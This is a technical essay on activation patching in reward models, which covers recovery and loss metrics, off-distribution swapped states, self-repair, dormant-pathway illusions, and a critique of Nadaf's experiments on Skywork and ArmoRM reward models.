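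Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the mixed case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, since restoring the head leaves the word "Peace" missing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe the components that denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

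Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP sublayers at once in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, then compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each sublayer separately. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum. They suggest that a joint swap blocks the target run's own information from flowing between the swapped layers, or that the layers together perform a step that none can perform alone. Swapping one sublayer at a time could therefore produce only small recoveries even where a short stretch of layers matters a great deal.

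For the same reason, a report that gives the recovery for a whole set of components should also give the size of the set. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

### Values below 0 and above 1

Neither share has to lie between 0 and 1. The preferred response may be better overall and still worse in some respect that the model cares about. Take

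r = 8a − 2b − 2

where a stands for accuracy and b for a length penalty that only the preferred response incurs. The scores are again 4 and −2. Denoising a raises the dispreferred response to 6, for a recovery of 1.33, because it gains the accuracy without the penalty. Denoising b lowers it to −4, for a recovery of −0.33. The two recoveries sum to 1, and nothing has gone wrong.

Negative components make it harder to judge whether a set of components is complete. If three components contribute 6, 6 and −6 points to a reward difference of 6, denoising the first alone gives a recovery of 1, even though the set leaves out two components of the same magnitude. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

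Large values occur in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examined sentences that lead the reader towards the wrong grammatical structure. For each of two sentence types, the study kept a chosen set of internal features, ablated the rest, and computed a normalised share of the logit difference. One set scored 0.20 and the other 3.48, about three and a half times the full model's score. A score of 3.48 means that the chosen set behaves differently from the complete network, perhaps because the omitted features normally reduce the output, so it is not a better result than 1. Values far outside the range can also come from off-distribution states.

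Often the cause is a small denominator. If two responses score 1.02 and 1.00, a swap that raises the lower score by 0.1 gives a recovery of 5. Kulumba and colleagues had this problem with one of their scoring methods, which produces closely spaced scores. Rounding makes the problem worse. Nadaf ran both reward models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. If two scores in that range differ by 0.06, their difference is only two rounding steps.

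### Averaging over pairs

A single pair with a small reward difference can dominate an average of recoveries. Suppose one pair has a reward difference of 6 and a swap moves the score by 4.5, while another has a difference of 0.1 and the swap moves the score by −0.2. The recoveries are 0.75 and −2, which average −0.63. Dividing the total movement by the total difference instead gives 4.3 / 6.1, or 0.70. A reader would conclude from the average that the component works against the preference, but from the ratio of totals that it accounts for most of the preference.

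Miller and colleagues found that this choice changed the scores of published language model circuits, with some individual examples far above 100% and others below 0%. The ratio of averages is steadier because it weights each pair by its reward difference:

Σ(r* − r⁻) / Σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

But this weighting favours pairs that are easy for the model. The Skywork model's average difference was 9.4 points on safety pairs and 4.5 on correctness pairs, so in a pooled figure a typical safety pair would count about twice as much as a typical correctness pair. If the two kinds of pair depend on different components, the pooled result will mostly reflect the safety pairs. It seems better to compute the ratio separately for each kind of pair and show the spread of individual recoveries next to each ratio.

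Researchers also have to decide how to handle pairs that the model ranks wrongly. These pairs have a negative reward difference, so in a pooled ratio they cancel part of the denominator. Kulumba and colleagues left out every case that their network ranked wrongly before the swap, which removed between 2% and 44% of cases, depending on the scoring method and the difficulty of the cases. The remaining cases show how the network gets a comparison right, and two networks that make different errors are tested on different cases. A researcher who wants to know why a reward model prefers a bad answer should keep the misranked pairs, analyse them separately, and label the responses by the model's own scores.

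### Zero ablation needs both responses

The preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a change that moves both scores equally leaves the preference unchanged. The effect of zero ablation therefore has to be measured on both responses, even though the method has no source run and so appears to need only one.

Suppose the politeness component described earlier adds 5 points to both responses. Zeroing it in the preferred response's run lowers that score from 4 to −1. Compared with the untouched −2 of the other response, the reward difference has shrunk from 6 to 1, an apparent loss of 0.83. Zeroing the component in both runs gives −1 and −7. The difference is still 6, and the true loss is 0. The correct formula uses both new scores, which the subscript 0 marks:

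loss = 1 − (r⁺₀ − r⁻₀) / (r⁺ − r⁻)

If the component instead adds 5 points to the preferred response and 3 to the other, zeroing it in both runs gives scores of −1 and −5. The loss is then 0.33, because the component contributes 2 of the 6 points of difference. Zeroing it only in the preferred run would again give a loss of 0.83.

The zero ablation mode in Nadaf's library intervenes only on the preferred response, so its output measures how much that response's score depends on a component. Dividing this output by the reward difference does not give the component's share of the preference. Mean ablation has the same problem.

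### How recovery relates to attribution

The last MLP sublayer is the one component for which attribution must agree with a swap at the last token. Only the final normalisation and the reward head follow it, so it cannot affect the score through other components.

To see this, leave the normalisation aside and let h′ be the residual stream at the last token just before the last MLP adds its output m:

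r = w · (h′ + m) + b

Copying the preferred response's m into the dispreferred response's run does not affect h′, which the network has already computed. The new score is

r* = w · (h′⁻ + m⁺) + b

and subtracting r⁻ leaves

r* − r⁻ = w · m⁺ − w · m⁻

The right-hand side is the MLP's attribution difference. The same steps for noising give r⁺ − r* = w · m⁺ − w · m⁻, so recovery and loss are equal for this sublayer, and calculating them doesn't require a swap. If the attribution difference is 1.8 and the reward difference is 6, both are 1.8 / 6 = 0.3.

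Normalisation makes the equality slightly inexact. The Llama models divide the final state by its root mean square, which the swap also changes. Suppose b = 0, the dispreferred response scores −2, and the swap adds 3 along the reward direction while increasing the root mean square by 10%. The new score is (−2 + 3) / 1.1, or 0.91, instead of 1. Nadaf's library omits the normalisation when it projects states onto the reward direction but applies it when it computes scores, so its attributions and patching effects can also be on different scales.

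These corrections cannot reduce a large effect to almost nothing in ordinary cases, so the derivation is useful for checking the code. If the last MLP has a large attribution difference but swapping its output barely changes the score, as in one of Nadaf's measurements, the first thing to check is whether the swap reached the last token.

For any earlier component, the change in score has two parts:

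r* − r(target) = w · Δc + Σ w · Δ(later outputs)

The first term is the direct effect, where Δc is the change in the component's output at the last token. The second term is the indirect effect, which adds up the changes that the swap causes in every later sublayer at that token. Attribution measures only the direct effect. Even the attention sublayer in the last layer has an indirect effect, because its output feeds into the last MLP.

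The worked example from the start of this section could arise if swapping an MLP in layer 3 added only 0.1 points directly and later attention sublayers used its output to add another 4.4. The recovery would be 0.75 and the attribution share 0.02. Conversely, noising a late component might remove 3 points directly while later sublayers restore 2.1, which would give a loss of 0.15 and an attribution share of 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this kind of compensation in language models.

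Unlike recoveries, attribution differences are shares of a total, because they and the embedding's attribution difference add up to the reward difference, apart from normalisation.

### Choosing what to measure

Besides reading the score itself, a researcher could use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the patched score into a probability of winning, or record whether the ranking has reversed. The table shows all three readouts for denoising patches on the pair that scores 4 and −2, where the patched dispreferred response is compared with the untouched preferred one.

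| Patched score | Recovery | Chance of beating the preferred response | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.33 | 0.03% | No |
| −2 (no effect) | 0 | 0.25% | No |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.7% | No |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 18% | No |
| 3.9 | 0.98 | 48% | No |
| 4.5 | 1.08 | 62% | Yes |

The first three points of improvement raise the probability by less than 5 percentage points, and the next three would raise it by about 45. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about language models, where adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Components mostly add to the residual stream. A reward model's raw score is roughly linear in that stream, unlike the probability, so using the raw score gives a component similar credit regardless of what the other components add.

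Probability is an especially poor metric for finding components that lower the score. In the table, a swap that lowers the response's score by 2 points lowers its chance by only 0.22 percentage points, because the chance was already near zero. Zhang and Nanda had this problem in GPT-2 small, which contains two attention heads that make the correct name less likely. The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the target run, so no swap could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold. With different replacement names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they missed both heads when they measured probability but still found them when they measured the logit difference.

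The choice of readout can also change where an effect appears to be. When Zhang and Nanda swapped MLP outputs during factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they compared effects at the last token of the subject with effects at its middle tokens. The last-token effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda with GPT-2 medium, the rank of the correct word jumps at around layer 15, but its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. The layer that seems most important to the model's answer therefore depends on which metric is used.

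For language models, both papers favour the logit difference. Its main advantage is that it is unaffected by anything that raises both candidate words' logits equally, such as a head that makes every name more likely. A single logit does change in such cases, and its zero is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the output. The score of a single response also has an arbitrary zero, which recovery cancels by subtracting one run's score from another's.

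The two subtractions differ, though, in how they respond to a swap that disrupts the network. The logits of two words come from the same run, so the disruption affects both. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such damage can look like partial recovery, because the target run starts out strongly favouring the wrong word and any disruption tends to weaken that preference. In a reward model, the damage affects only the patched response's score, while the other score stays fixed. If disrupted states tend to score badly, the damage will appear as a loss under noising and as negative recovery under denoising. A component that shows both may seem important only because patching it disrupts the network.

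Counting reversed rankings is the least sensitive option. Denoising reverses the ranking only if the recovery exceeds 1, so even a swap that transfers the entire score produces just a tie. Four components that each supply a quarter of the difference would all appear irrelevant. A researcher can make the test less strict by swapping the component in both directions and comparing the two patched scores. The new reward difference is then

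(r⁺ − r⁻) × (1 − recovery − loss)

and the ranking reverses when recovery and loss sum to more than 1. Kulumba and colleagues define a measure along these lines, rank recovery, whose formula uses patched scores for both texts and counts how often the right one still scores higher. They prefer it for their main results because it involves no division by a small difference. The price is that it discards the size of every effect.

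The change in raw score is the best starting point for exploring a reward model, with recovery and loss computed from it where the reward difference is large enough. Reversed rankings are more useful at the end, for testing a complete set of components. Heimersheim and Nanda accept yes-or-no measures for that purpose because researchers often want to explain whether the model gets the answer right. They also recommend computing several measures every time, since extra measures add almost no computing time to the runs.

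## When a swapped state misleads

A recovery can be calculated correctly and still support the wrong conclusion. The swap may create a state that the network never produces on real text, later layers may offset the swap's effect, or a swap along a single direction may act through a normally idle pathway. Researchers have studied these problems almost entirely in ordinary language models and small artificial networks, so nobody knows how common they are in reward models.

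### States the network never produces

During a swap, part of the network's state comes from one text and the rest from another. Each part is normal on its own, but the combination may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc. If the radius is 1, the source state could be (1, 0) and the target state (0, 1), both on the edge. Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem, because any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others.

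In a reward model, the two coordinates might represent features that nearly always occur together, such as a refusal and an apologetic tone. Swapping only one of them gives later layers a combination they were not trained to handle.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in Llama language models. They added the average difference between two classes of states, replaced states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that describes a state as a sum of a few learned features), and swapped directions found by an automatic search. All three produced states measurably further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. They did not measure swaps of whole sublayer outputs between two responses, which is the usual experiment on a reward model.

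An experiment can still give valid results when a swapped state is off-distribution. If the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then adding v to the state h gives W(h + v) = Wh, and the change has no effect on anything that depends on W's output. For example, at the last token, just before the reward head, any change perpendicular to the reward direction leaves the score the same, apart from the effect of normalisation. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless, but only relative to a particular claim. A change that cancels out in the matrix product as a whole can still mislead someone studying the product's individual terms.

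Harm arises when the abnormal state activates a computation that ordinary inputs leave idle. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with a four-number state h and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. Natural states of class A score above zero, and those of class B score zero. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

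| State | h | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states score above zero, but in case 1 the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero for every natural state. From the scores alone, the experiment seems to confirm that the average difference carries the class. A researcher would have to compare the hidden units with those in natural runs to discover the role of u₃.

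Grant and colleagues check their interpretation by moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two A states, where the score drops to zero. This evidence is weaker than it seems because that point is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network never produces either.

An abnormal state can also have no visible effect on one input but a large effect on another. In an extended version of the network, a context value pushes the output towards a third class, C. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 leads to C, but with it any value above 0.75 does. Grant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how far altered states diverge from natural ones and to repeat the intervention in other contexts, though nobody can test every context. They have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

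### The divergence check in reward-lens

Nadaf's library turns these ideas into an automatic check:

1. Run the reward model on a set of ordinary responses and record each component's output.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each component's outputs by estimating their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. For each swap, compute the Mahalanobis distance of the inserted output a, which is its distance from the mean relative to the normal variation in each direction: D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).
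4. Flag the swap if D is greater than 2.
5. Label a flagged swap harmless if it changes the score by less than 10% of the reward difference, and "pernicious" otherwise.
6. Compute a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components with a pernicious label, and warn the user if it is below 0.7.

With 64 sublayers, 20 pernicious labels give a reliability score of 0.69 and trigger the warning.

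Nadaf reports no results from this check and gives no sample size for the Gaussian fit. The Skywork model's outputs have 4,096 entries, and a sample of n states varies in at most n − 1 directions around its mean. With fewer than 4,097 states, the estimated covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and the distance in step 3 is undefined.

Nadaf's main experiments used about 695 preference pairs per model. Taking one state from each of those 1,390 responses would leave at least 2,707 directions with an estimated variance of zero. Adding a small constant to every variance makes the covariance matrix invertible, but that arbitrary constant determines the distance in the zero-variance directions. Using every token's state would enlarge the sample, though states from the same response are far from independent.

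The threshold would be wrong even with a perfect estimate. In one dimension, about 95% of a Gaussian's values lie within a distance of 2 from the mean. In d dimensions, the average squared distance is d, so a typical natural state with 4,096 entries lies about √4,096 = 64 from the mean. If the library applies the formula as Nadaf gives it, it will flag practically every state, natural or not. Step 5 would then label as pernicious any swap with an effect of at least 10%, and the reliability score would fall just because more components mattered. A better threshold would be a distance based on natural states left out of the fit, such as the distance that only 1% of them exceed.

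The check is also poorly suited to noising and denoising, because the inserted output comes from a real response and is usually normal for its component. The exception is when the responses differ in length and a state from mid-response is inserted at the last token. Even a normal output may combine abnormally with the rest of the target run, so it would be better to test the residual stream at several later layers after the swap. The check makes more sense for zero ablation, where the inserted values themselves are unnatural.

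Effect size is also a poor guide to harm. An unusual state can produce a large effect through the model's normal mechanism, and a state that has a small effect on one pair can have a large effect on another. Grant and colleagues outline a more direct test, which is to project the altered state onto a flat approximation of the nearest natural states, then check whether the part left over changes the output. They warn that this test is approximate too, and it needs enough natural states near the altered one.

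### When later layers offset the swap

The backup heads in GPT-2 small showed that a small effect does not prove a component irrelevant. *The Hydra Effect* describes two ways this can happen. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score. In erasure, a later component subtracts whatever the earlier one adds, so the net contribution is zero. In self-repair, the later component adds the 3 points only when the earlier one fails to. Removing the earlier component leaves the score unchanged in both cases, but its 3 points are part of the ordinary score only in self-repair.

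*The Hydra Effect* reports experiments on Chinchilla 7B, an ordinary language model, with 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one sublayer at a time with that sublayer's output on other prompts, and measured how much each later sublayer contributed to the logit of the model's most likely next word. In one example, when they replaced the attention output in layer 18, the attention sublayer in layer 20 contributed more, and MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the explanation, although earlier work had suggested it was.

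*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour for single attention heads, across several families of ordinary language models and on general text. It measured self-repair as the head's indirect effect, including any change in the final normalisation. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so no fixed correction factor can convert a measured loss into a component's ordinary contribution.

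Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from later components. Replacing a head's output often reduces the norm of the final residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

In a reward model, the same rescaling could hide or exaggerate an effect, depending on the sign of the score. If we leave out the constant b, and a swap removes 1 point and shrinks the divisor by 5%, a score of 4 becomes 3 / 0.95 = 3.16, a fall of 0.84. A score of −2 becomes −3 / 0.95 = −3.16, a fall of 1.16, even though the component did the same thing both times. Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping the divisor from the unaltered run, which removes the discrepancy, and avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the divisor most.

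Layers can also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open language models, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the previous layer. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, they varied how much of one layer's output reached the next. Doubling that output strengthened the opposition. Removing it could make the next layer's output point in the same direction as the missing output and partly replace it, most strongly in early layers.

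Patrawala and colleagues found that, along some directions, the next layer fully cancelled a change. If a swap inserts a difference between two responses along such a direction, the next layer will remove it. They tested no reward models, but the pattern may well survive reward training, since it also appears in instruction-tuned models and the Skywork reward model starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping neighbouring layers together would reduce the problem.

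Researchers can detect compensation without extra runs by recording every later sublayer's attribution at the last token before and after the swap. If these attributions change in the opposite direction to the swapped component's own, later layers have offset part of the effect. If a sublayer was erasing, its attribution starts with the opposite sign to the component's and shrinks after the swap. If it repairs, its attribution starts near zero and grows.

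Nadaf attributes the near-zero effects of swaps at late MLPs to parallel pathways that compensate, but does not test this explanation. It cannot apply to the last MLP, because no other sublayer comes after it.

### Swaps along a single direction

Swapping one direction instead of a whole component is meant to give a more precise answer, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how it can give a false one. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second value to the third, so the output equals x. The first value has no connection to the output.

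If we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the state from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0) / √2, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap recovers the whole difference in output, but it does so through the middle value, which is zero for every ordinary input. The last value, which normally carries x to the output, does not change.

The direction works because it combines two unrelated ones. One is disconnected: it differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output. The other is dormant: it can affect the output but does not differ between the inputs. If δ is the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction, the swap adds

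½ δ (u_disconnected + u_dormant)

to the target state, so a difference that the network ignores moves the output through the dormant direction. MLP sublayers have ample room for this. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed a residual stream of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the sublayer's output.

Makelov and colleagues report such a case in GPT-2 small, on a name-completion task. An automatic search found a direction in an MLP sublayer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although an earlier study of the task by Wang and colleagues had found that this sublayer contributed very little. However, Makelov and colleagues also describe a direction for the same information that passed further tests, and they consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

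Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real states vary in many directions, and that there is no reason for these to avoid the directions that later weights ignore. A faithful direction will therefore often have a disconnected part too.

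Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its disconnected part and checking whether the effect survives. The reply applies this test to (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues themselves regard as genuine. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect, so the test wrongly rejects the direction. The test also ranks it below the misleading direction, which keeps 40% of the effect.

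However, the result depends on the vector's length. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales the connected part to length 1, which they expect to make the discrepancy larger. Working through the swap gives the opposite result, because the output becomes 5 and the genuine direction passes. But the misleading direction passes too. This network has one output, so only one direction can affect it, and rescaling turns the connected part of either vector into that direction. A reward head also has a single output, so the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones there. It may still help inside an MLP sublayer, whose weights have many outputs.

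The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues point out that swaps in the MLP sublayers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the logit difference moved. A swap can move that difference a long way but rarely reverse the answer, so the low percentage shows that the effect was too weak to control the model's choice, not that it was absent.

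Makelov and colleagues' concern seems decisive when the goal is to find where a preference forms, because a value that is zero in both ordinary runs cannot explain why their scores differ. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported dormant pathway as an interesting fact about the network, and it may be one. A researcher can check for such a pathway by measuring, in the two unaltered runs, the activity through which the swap acts. It is also a warning sign if swapping one direction has a much larger effect than swapping the whole component that contains it.

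Even without a dormant pathway, a badly chosen direction can inflate recovery. For a swap along a unit vector u just before the reward head, leaving normalisation aside,

recovery = (u · Δh)(w · u) / (w · Δh)

where Δh is the source state minus the target state. Suppose the states differ by 2 along the reward direction and by 10 along a perpendicular direction that the head ignores. A swap along the line halfway between these directions gives a recovery of 3. An automatic search for high recovery would favour such a direction over the reward direction itself, which gives exactly 1.

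### Controls for a swap study

The following controls are recommendations based on the problems above. Each could show that an apparent finding is wrong, and Nadaf's experiments include none of them.

- Swap random components and compare their effects with those of the chosen ones. The random sets should have the same size and contain the same kinds of component from similar layers, since a swap in an early layer can disturb far more later computation than one near the end.
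- Swap states between two responses to the same prompt that have nearly equal scores. Compare raw changes in score instead of recoveries. A change does not prove disruption, because equal scores can hide differences that cancel out. If the component simply adds to the score, though, exchanging source and target should reverse the sign of the change. Disruption is more likely to lower the score both times.
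- Insert states from an unrelated response to another prompt, at response positions only. If this lowers the preferred response's score as much as states from its dispreferred partner do, the experiment shows that the score needs the component's normal output, but not that the component carries the difference between the two responses.
- Run both noising and denoising on every component that the study names, since compensation may hide its effect in only one direction.
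- Choose components and directions on one set of preference pairs and report their effects on another, with no prompts in common. The largest of 64 noisy effects on a single pair will probably shrink on new data. Held-out pairs do not rule out a dormant pathway, because the misleading swap in the toy network works for every pair of inputs.

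## Experiments that swap responses inside scalar reward models

Nadaf's April 2026 study appears to be the only published experiment that swaps internal states between a preferred and a dispreferred response inside scalar reward models. Nadaf observed two reward models on about 695 preference pairs each, but ran swaps on only three pairs per model. The closest other study, *Alignment is Localized* (2025), swaps states between two ordinary language models and measures changes in the log-probability of a response rather than in a reward score.

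### The two models and their reward directions

Both models have 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has an ordinary reward head. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores a response on 19 objectives, then combines the scores using weights that sum to one. A small gating network computes the weights from the prompt's last hidden state, so the same objective can have a different weight for different prompts.

The pairs came from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Nadaf used 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. On a separate set of test pairs, Skywork ranked 93.5% correctly and ArmoRM 94.2%.

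Because of the gate, ArmoRM has no single reward direction that holds for every prompt. Nadaf's library instead uses the plain average of the 19 objectives' weight vectors, which can miss a large difference in reward. Suppose a model has two objectives, and the preferred response scores 1 point higher on the first and 1 point lower on the second. The responses score the same under the plain average, but if the gate gives the first objective a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the preferred response's reward is actually 0.8 higher.

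The approximation also seems avoidable. The gate depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the weights are the same in both runs. For any one pair, ArmoRM therefore does have a reward direction:

w(x) = Σ g_k(x) w_k

Here g_k(x) is the gate's weight for objective k on prompt x, and w_k is that objective's weight vector, after the linear correction that ArmoRM applies to its scores. A researcher could compute w(x) once per prompt and use it for both responses. Nadaf used the average instead, so the observational results for ArmoRM are much less trustworthy than those for Skywork.

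### The depth at which the difference appears

To follow the reward difference through the network, Nadaf takes the residual stream at the last token after each layer, projects it onto the reward direction, and subtracts the dispreferred response's result from the preferred one's:

Δ(ℓ) = w · (h⁺(ℓ) − h⁻(ℓ))

Nadaf defines the crystallisation depth as the point at which Δ first reaches half of its final value, given as a fraction of the network's depth. Finding it takes two ordinary runs and no intervention. The table shows its mean and standard deviation over pairs, along with the average size of the final difference in each model's own units.

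| Type of pair | Skywork depth | Skywork difference | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

Skywork reaches half of the difference only at about the 29th of its 32 layers, whatever the type of pair. Nadaf takes this as a sign that a single mechanism assembles the preference near the output. ArmoRM reaches half of the difference earlier and at a much less consistent layer, which Nadaf attributes to its many objectives and its gate.

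The size of the final differences may explain the ArmoRM figures. Crystallisation depth is the first point at which Δ passes half its final value, and Δ can easily do this by accident when the final value is small. For example, if Δ happens to reach 0.5 at layer 10, it has passed the halfway mark of 0.4 for a pair whose final difference is 0.8, but not the mark of 3 for a pair whose final difference is 6. Pairs with small differences will therefore tend to give early and erratic depths. ArmoRM's four depths fall in the same order as its four average differences, from correctness (a difference of 0.02 and a depth of 0.64) to safety (0.10 and 0.78). Four values have a 1 in 24 chance of lining up like this by luck, but plotting each pair's depth against its own difference would show whether the size of the difference is responsible.

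Skywork's late depth looks more reliable, since its average differences are large and its depths vary little. But it describes only one direction, so an earlier layer could hold the difference along another, and the last layers might only convert it into the form the reward head uses. Leaving out the final normalisation may also push the halfway mark later, because the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer and its projection grows with it. Nadaf reports that the depths barely depend on this choice but gives no figures.

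*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared responses' hidden states in a policy model, the model that writes the responses. States were less similar between responses with different preference labels than between responses with the same label, and this gap widened gradually with depth rather than appearing suddenly at 0.90. This is consistent with Nadaf's result but adds little support for it.

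Nadaf also compared the two models' Δ curves on one representative pair per type. After rescaling, the curves correlated at 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness. Nadaf presents these correlations only as a reason for further study, and they may not justify even that, because any two curves that rise from near zero to one will correlate strongly. For example, x² and x⁸ correlate at 0.84, although they reach half of their final value at depths of 0.71 and 0.92, close to the averages for ArmoRM and Skywork.

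### The last MLPs dominate attribution

Nadaf next computed every sublayer's attribution for each pair and counted the pairs for which each sublayer was among the ten largest. In both models, and for all three types with 200 pairs, the last MLP (layer 31, counting from zero) was in the top ten for at least 192 pairs. In Skywork, the layer 30 MLP was in the top ten almost as often, for 195 to 197 pairs. In ArmoRM, the layer 30 MLP was in the top ten for only 139 helpfulness pairs and 152 correctness pairs, and on safety pairs the second most frequent sublayer was an MLP in layer 12.

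The lists also differed less between types of pair in Skywork than in ArmoRM. Nadaf took the ten most frequent components for each type and, for each two lists, divided the number of shared components by the number of distinct components across both. The values were 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork (nine or ten shared components) and 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM (six to eight). This measures overlap between attributions, although Nadaf calls it overlap between circuits, and Skywork's swap results point to different leading components for helpfulness and correctness.

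Another observational result, from Tanwar and Atanasova, suggests that mostly the same neurons process preferred and dispreferred responses. They compared neuron activations on the two responses in small reward models based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2. The root-mean-square difference across neurons was 0.0026 for models trained for helpfulness, 0.0082 for models trained for harmlessness and 0.0023 for models trained for both.

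That conclusion is plausible, but whether a difference of 0.008 is small depends on the typical size of the activations. It is tiny if they are around 1 and large if they are around 0.01. Even a tiny average difference can determine the score if it lies along a direction to which the reward head is sensitive.

### An intervention that repeats the attribution

Nadaf also tried adding directions to the residual stream. The library extracts a direction for each of six concepts from contrasting pairs of texts: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. It then adds between −2 and 2 times that direction at the last token and records the score. Skywork's score changed almost perfectly linearly with the multiplier, which Nadaf counts as strong evidence that the model represents agreement linearly.

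By default, the library extracts and adds these directions at the final layer. Only the normalisation and the reward head come after that, so any small addition, even a random one, must produce a nearly straight line. The slopes confirm this. Dividing each of the six concepts' slopes by the cosine between that concept's direction and the reward direction gives values from 2.82 to 2.95. The intervention therefore measures roughly the cosine multiplied by a constant.

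In ArmoRM, the same division gives values from 0.046 to 0.10. A spread this wide is expected if the average of the 19 weight vectors is a poor approximation of the direction the model uses on a given prompt.

Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet adding the concept direction for either one raised Skywork's score by a similar amount, with slopes of 0.77 and 0.71. Both directions probably contain something else that the two sets of example texts share, such as a general difference between good and bad responses.

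### The swap results

For the swaps, Nadaf used only the first pair of each type except verbosity. For each pair, the library ran noising on each of the 64 sublayers. Nadaf then ranked the sublayers by the size of their effect on the score and by the size of their attribution, and correlated the two rankings.

| Type of pair | Skywork rank correlation | Skywork p-value | ArmoRM rank correlation | ArmoRM p-value |
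|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |

The average is −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Attribution therefore did not predict the swap effects, and on Skywork's helpfulness pair the sublayers with the largest attributions tended to have the smallest effects.

On that pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but swapping late MLPs barely changed the score. The largest effects came from swapping components at the start of the network, with 30.31 points for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second, and 6.09 for the first attention sublayer. On the correctness pair, the largest effects came from the attention sublayers in layers 11, 9 and 14, at 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03 points. ArmoRM also showed a mismatch between attributions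 and swap effects, though its effects were about 300 times smaller because its scores have a much smaller scale.

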